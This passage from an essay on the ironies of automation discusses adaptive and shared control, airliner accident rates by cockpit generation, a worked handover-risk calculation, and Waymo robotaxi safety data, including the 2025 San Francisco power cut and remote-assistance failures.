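Adaptive automation moves tasks between the machine and the operator as conditions change, usually according to the operator's workload. The machine takes over some tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the workload drops, so that the operator stays involved. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the number of waiting tasks determined when a computer took over decisions. If the operator was controlling by hand, the computer took over as soon as one other task was waiting. If an autopilot was on, the computer took over only when three were waiting.

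Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether returning a task to people makes them better monitors. Participants in a simulated flight steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to catch the failures it missed. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly took it over. The other participants never did. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, but the first two detected significantly more after the automation resumed.

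Ten minutes is little time to give up for this improvement. The experiment doesn't show why the change worked. It could have given people a better feel for the engine readings or simply reminded them to look. A fixed schedule worked too, without using workload as the trigger, which helps designers because a timer is much easier to build than a device that measures how busy somebody is.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved the handling of failures by about 0.3 standard deviations. A typical person with adaptive automation therefore handled failures better than about 62% of those without it, though the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large. Systems that changed the allocation of tasks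 because the person was performing badly had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and some participants found them stressful. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

Adaptive automation also requires the operator to keep track of who is doing what. If the machine takes over a task without making this clear, the task may go undone, as happens in a badly organised team when each person leaves it to another. The machine may also offer help when operators least want it. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but often overrode it when loads were heavy.

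In shared control, the person and the machine act together on the same task. For example, a car might gently turn the steering wheel while the driver steers, or an autopilot might control an aircraft's height while the pilot controls its direction. Leaving people part of the work is meant to keep them informed and preserve some of their skill. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives another reason to avoid turning controllers into passive monitors: society may still hold them responsible for the result.

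Sharing control with a machine may not help people detect failures. In Ephrath and Curry's 1977 landing experiment, pilots who shared control with an autopilot missed failures only in the direction they were controlling by hand. Sharing control may still help pilots take over, because their hands are already on the controls, but the experiment measured only detection. If the machine suddenly stops doing its share, the person also has to do a harder job than the one they have been practising.

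### When a remedy enlarges the problem

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the standard remedies of human-factors specialists (training, procedures, design and automation) can all worsen the problems they address. No designer can foresee the work exactly, and a system keeps running because people vary what they do where the design doesn't fit. In Hollnagel and Dekker's view, specialists think of people as unreliable components and try to make them behave more uniformly.

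They apply this to each remedy. Training may teach people only what the designer thinks the job requires. A procedure can be wrong for an unusual situation, and departing from it may then be safer than following it. Automation accepts only the inputs its designer defined, so the operator has to act like a machine as well. For design, they cite a 1996 study of operating theatres by Cook and Woods. A new patient-monitoring system did not suit the rapid changes in blood pressure during heart operations, so before every operation the staff went through a long routine of labelling channels and arranging windows to produce a usable screen, which they came to call the "normal" screen.

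The argument is plausible, but Hollnagel and Dekker present no new data, and some of their examples don't show that a remedy made things worse. The operating-theatre study shows that staff had extra work, but not whether patients were worse off than with the old monitors. They also discuss the 737 MAX under training, although its pilots got too little training. Breaking a rule is sometimes safer, but a manager can't work out from that how often it is. Variation can also help or harm, as it did among the three MAX crews.

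Better evidence for their conclusion comes from experiments in which a remedy failed, such as making doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer or, in Ephrath's study, giving operators computer help. These results mean that a designer should test a remedy as carefully as the automation it is meant to correct, though they don't mean that remedies are generally harmful.

Hollnagel and Dekker also suggest asking workers directly what gets in their way. One of their questions is, "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make the system work?

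### Writing down and testing what operators must do

Designers can check each response they expect from operators before anyone's safety depends on it. They write down how much time the operator has, what information and practice the response needs, and how people like the eventual operators performed when they tried it. The FAA recommends that airlines do part of this by listing each manoeuvre that pilots fly by hand, along with the tasks, knowledge and skills it requires.

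An engineer might first design the dye plant with alarms but no interlock. At 25 °C, 40 kg of unreacted acid builds up every hour. If the cooling system can safely handle 20 kg, the operator has half an hour to stop the feed to a cold batch. With the stuck valve, the operator has only the five minutes calculated earlier.

| Expected response | Time | Information needed | Practice needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
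| Stop the feed to a cold batch | 30 minutes | An alarm with its own thermometer | Regular drills | Unannounced fault on a simulator |
| Open the spare valve when the cooling valve sticks | 5 minutes | The valve's actual position | Part of a batch by hand each month | Simulated sticking at different stages of a batch |
| Decide when to restart the feed | Several hours, with the feed off | The temperature history and the amount of unreacted acid | Past batches to diagnose | Recorded batches, some of them unsafe to restart |

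Before running the tests, the designer spends a few shifts in the control room and learns that one person looks after three reactors at night and answers the telephone. The simulator test therefore has to include the other reactors and the calls. The designer chooses 12 operators from all the shifts, including recent recruits who have never run a feed by hand.

Suppose nine of the 12 operators stop the feed to the cold batch in time. The safety analysis assumed that one operator in ten would fail, but one in four did. Even if the assumption were correct, three or more of 12 people would fail in about one test in nine, so the result doesn't disprove it. The result doesn't support it either, and a test of 12 people is too small to show that the failure rate is below one in ten. A larger test would cost more than an interlock that stops the feed automatically, so the designer installs the interlock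 and removes this response from the operator's list.

Suppose only four of the 12 operators open the spare valve within five minutes. More drills might help a little, but an alarm on the valve's position would give operators 39 minutes, so the designer adds one and repeats the test. The restart decision stays with the operator because it depends on circumstances the program may have no data on, such as a mistake in an earlier delivery of acid. In the test, some operators restart unsafe batches because the screen shows only the current temperature. The designer adds a chart of the past few hours and an estimate of the unreacted acid, then tests the decision again with different operators and batches.

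Someone also needs to be responsible for the table after the plant opens. If managers later give the night operator a fourth reactor, the designer's results no longer apply, and somebody has to run the tests again.

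## When more automation is safer despite these problems

Airliners have become far safer over the same decades in which computers took over most routine flying. Anyone who worries about the ironies of automation has to explain that record. Pilots may be losing skills, but most people would accept that because fewer passengers die.

### Accident rates by generation of airliner

Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations by cockpit technology. The table gives the latest accident rates from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026). Each rate is a ten-year average, but the averages for the two oldest generations end much earlier because few of those aircraft still fly.

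| Generation | Main automation | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| Third, from 1980 | Flight management computer, electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Computers that can limit what the pilot commands | 0.04 | 2025 |

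The first rate is about sixty times the last, but many things besides the aircraft changed in between. Airbus also credits regulation, safety culture and better training. For example, training crews to work together became standard in the 1980s, and airlines later adopted formal systems for managing risk. A first-generation jet flown by a modern airline would probably crash less often than it did in the 1970s.

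The third and fourth generations flew during the same ten years, so comparing them avoids most of this problem. The newer aircraft still had less than a third of the older ones' accident rate. Airbus has an interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The 737 MAX belongs to the third generation, so its two crashes are included in that group's rate. Airbus also left out the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth-generation rate only to about 0.05.

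Some of the automation behind this improvement leaves the pilot's job largely intact. Terrain warnings alert pilots that they are about to hit the ground, but the pilots still fly the aircraft. Like the interlock on the dye reactor, the limits on fourth-generation aircraft, called flight envelope protection, block dangerous commands but take away little practice. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third, and the fourth had none in the last decade. Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, was a fourth-generation aircraft that had lost this protection along with its airspeed readings.

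The flight management computer is different because it navigates for the pilot. The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues struggled to navigate without it, yet Airbus partly credits it for an 87% fall in fatal collisions with terrain between the second and third generations of aircraft. Pilots' navigation skills have probably weakened, even as the accidents those skills used to prevent have become rarer.

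The overall rate doesn't improve every year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, compared with a five-year average of six. IATA counts more kinds of aircraft than Airbus does.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a machine hands control back to its operator once every 1,000 hours, and the operator fails to cope one time in 20. If every failure causes an accident, there is one accident every 20,000 hours. The company then buys better automation, which hands over control only once every 100,000 hours. The operator loses practice and now fails half the time, so there is one accident every 200,000 hours.

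The new system is ten times as safe as the old one. But a designer who assumed that operators would stay as good as before would have predicted one accident in 2,000,000 hours, which is ten times too optimistic. The table also shows what would happen if the new automation were less reliable.

| System | One handover in | Operator fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old automation | 1,000 hours | 1 in 20 | 20,000 hours |
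| New, as the designer predicted | 100,000 hours | 1 in 20 | 2,000,000 hours |
| New, with unpractised operators | 100,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 200,000 hours |
| Less reliable version | 10,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 20,000 hours |
| Least reliable version | 5,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 10,000 hours |

Accidents become more frequent when:

new chance of failing ÷ old chance of failing > old handover rate ÷ new handover rate

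In the last row, operators fail ten times as often but handovers are only five times rarer, so accidents double. This effect is limited because the failure rate can't exceed 100%. An operator who used to fail one time in 20 can get at most 20 times worse, so if handovers become more than 20 times rarer, accidents from failed handovers must fall. An operator who used to fail one time in 1,000 can get up to 1,000 times worse. Automation is therefore most likely to do harm where operators used to recover almost every time and the new machine is only moderately more reliable than the old one.

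Operators may also fail in a larger share of handovers without losing any skill, because engineers tend to automate the easy cases first and the remaining ones are harder on average. The calculation also leaves out accidents in which the machine never hands over control, for instance because it doesn't detect the problem.

Bainbridge's argument can hold even if total accidents fall. The irony here is that they fall far less than the designer expected. If the company runs 1,000 of these machines for 2,000 hours a year each, automation cuts its accidents from 100 a year to ten, but the designer had promised one. Restoring the operator's skill would prevent nine of those ten, so that skill matters more at each handover than the low accident rate suggests.

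### Lifts and driverless metros

A designer can also stop expecting anyone to take over immediately. Attendants once drove lifts with a lever. In a modern lift, interlocks stop the car from moving while a door is open, and brakes grip the guide rails if the car goes too fast. Passengers who get stuck press an alarm button and wait for a technician, who doesn't have to act within seconds.

Driverless metros work in much the same way. Lille, in France, opened one in 1983, the year of Bainbridge's paper. If something goes wrong, the train can usually stop while staff in a control centre decide what to do or send somebody to it. They still need skill, especially to evacuate a tunnel, but they normally have time to find out what has happened.

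Lifts and metros run in spaces that other traffic can't enter. They also meet Bainbridge's condition for an automatic response, because stopping them is usually safe and has few drawbacks. A car can also stop almost anywhere, but it may block an ambulance.

### Robotaxi crash data

Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, so unlike Level 3 cars, they don't rely on anyone inside to take over. Often nobody is inside. The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company.

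By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that, regardless of fault, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

According to Waymo, the 95% figure represents 55 fewer crashes, so human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. Waymo could have been lucky to have so few, but luck is very unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even nine crashes would have been about 85% fewer than the human figure.

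The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception.

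These data have other limits. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive on urban roads mapped in advance. They have also driven too few miles to conclude much about deaths. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so 270 million miles at the national average would bring only three or four deaths.

Good results in cities may not carry over to faster roads either. In November 2026 California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

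Crash statistics also leave out the harm a car can do by standing still.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold.

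Waymo gave its own account a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

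Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in self-driving safety, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

A rough calculation shows how such a backlog can arise. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. If every car asked for help once an hour on an ordinary day, 25 workers could answer them all. But if 1,000 cars asked at once, all 70 workers would need about seven minutes to answer them. By then, the first cars answered would have reached another dark junction and asked again.

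Sharing remote workers among many cars is efficient as long as the cars need help at different times. A power cut makes them all need help at once, much as one fault at the Texaco refinery set off hundreds of alarms. A test with one car and one remote worker would not reveal this problem.

Waymo says its remote workers are not a fallback for its driving. In its February 2026 letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the company wrote that these workers neither steer the cars nor watch them continuously. They respond to the car's requests for advice, usually within seconds, and the car can reject the advice. The car resolves most of these requests itself before a person replies, and it does all the braking and swerving needed to avoid a collision. In contrast, the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had to prevent a crash in the last few seconds.

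But a car that waits in a traffic lane for an answer depends on the person who gives it. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, proposes a useful test. A car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a safe condition by itself. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it should arguably count as Level 3. By this test, some of Waymo's cars had a human fallback that evening, although the human was in an office and the cars didn't need an answer to avoid a crash.

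Remote workers can also give wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

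Senator Markey's staff think the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is plausible for some kinds of advice, since a car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. It is much less able to reject an answer about the bus, because its own uncertainty prompted the question. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty when checking a computer that was supposed to make better decisions than they did.

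Outsiders can't put a handover rate into the formula above because these companies don't disclose how much they rely on remote staff. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars or say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

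After the power cut, Waymo updated its cars to recognise a regional outage and cross dark junctions with less hesitation, and it says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. The software change should help more, because the cars will send fewer questions in the conditions that overload staff. It also removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary, so the company needs good evidence that the cars handle these junctions safely without it. From July 2026, California law requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds.

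### The cliff-edge principle

Some researchers would avoid most of these difficulties by skipping the stage at which a machine can do nearly all of a task. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, call this the "cliff-edge" principle. Under it, designers would keep a person in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then switch to full automation in one step. Human involvement would stay high and then drop suddenly, instead of falling in steps as it does under the usual approach.

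The idea builds on Norman's objection to half-intelligent automation. In the meantime, Young and Stanton still accept machines that handle a small part of a task without conscious effort from the driver, such as a car's stability control, and machines that do what people can't.

They would also use the sensors behind automation to inform the driver. Adaptive cruise control, for example, uses radar to keep a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Its supporters justified it partly on the grounds that more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end crashes. Young and Stanton suggest that the same radar could instead warn drivers that they are too close or closing too fast. The driver would stay in control and keep practising, and would not suddenly have to take over if the warning system failed.

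If people wait for automation to improve before using it, accidents will happen that imperfect automation would have prevented. Young and Stanton expected that cars would need a human fallback for several decades. They cite models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, though they doubt that such estimates account for how automation affects drivers.

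In the worked example, a company that waited ten years for perfect automation would have 1,000 accidents instead of 100. Warnings and better displays might prevent some of the extra 900, but they would have to be remarkably good to prevent most of them. Perfect reliability is therefore too strict a condition for automating. But the least reliable version in the table would double the number of accidents, and the company should certainly wait rather than use it. A designer should compare the total accident rate under partial automation, including its effect on operators, to the rate when a well-supported person is in control.

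Robotaxis both support the principle and complicate it. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Waymo as a company that skipped partial automation because of the problems it causes for people. But Waymo deployed its cars before they were perfect, and its crash record suggests that this was the right choice, at least on city streets. Developers also can't easily skip the intermediate stage in testing, because somebody usually has to sit in the prototype and watch it, which was the job of Uber's operator in Tempe.

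### A dispute over the future of human-factors research

If machines can do whole tasks safely, there may be less need for research on how people supervise them. Joost de Winter, who had defended the Fitts list with Dodou, and Yke Bauke Eisma argued in 2024 that human factors was a fading discipline. The journal *Ergonomics* published ten replies in 2025, and de Winter and Eisma answered them in *Ergonomics and human factors* (2025).

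De Winter and Eisma think human-factors researchers have fallen behind AI and will become irrelevant unless they learn to use it. They note that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had covered billions of kilometres by the end of 2024, yet they found effectively no human-factors articles analysing it. They expect AI to do much of the designing and evaluating of products. They also think talk of operators losing situation awareness is becoming less relevant as AI increasingly works alongside people and helps them think.

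In a demonstration of what AI can already do, a Google model rated pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 experiment. Its ratings correlated strongly with the errors and reading times of the 176 participants. This is a promising way to screen designs cheaply, but nine dials are very few, and the model may have learned about the classic study from its training data. Reading a dial is also much simpler than noticing a rare fault after years of reliable automation.

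Most of the replies disagreed that the field was fading, and several pointed to its influence on safety rules and its growth in China, Latin America and Africa. Others shared some of the concern. Hancock and Hancock warned that faster-moving fields could overshadow it, Shorrock and Cebola thought practitioners largely ignored its research, and Walker and Greening found the original criticism too mild. De Winter and Eisma replied that memberships, conferences and regulations show activity but don't prove that the research improves anything.

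Endsley and Sasangohar accused de Winter and Eisma of choosing their evidence selectively. One disagreement is over whether situation awareness predicts how well people perform. Endsley and Sasangohar cite a review that found an average correlation of 0.46, while de Winter and Eisma cite one that found 0.26. Situation awareness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance by the higher figure and about a fifteenth by the lower one. De Winter and Eisma add that even a solid correlation would not show that "low situation awareness" means anything more than being distracted.

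The two sides also disagree about Tesla, much as they do about airliners. In their 2024 article, de Winter and Eisma used the company as an example of a manufacturer that had ignored research on automation's harmful effects with no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents. Endsley and Sasangohar pointed to recalls and documented deaths. They also argued that nobody can properly compare automated with manual driving in similar conditions, because US law doesn't require carmakers to provide the detailed accident data needed.

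The lack of data makes it hard to accept de Winter and Eisma's broader prediction. AI may well take over much of the routine testing of displays and questionnaires, but it can't learn from records that companies keep private, such as how often remote workers help robotaxis and how often those workers are wrong. San Francisco's power cut showed that removing the driver can create a new human job, and researchers still know little about how well people do it.
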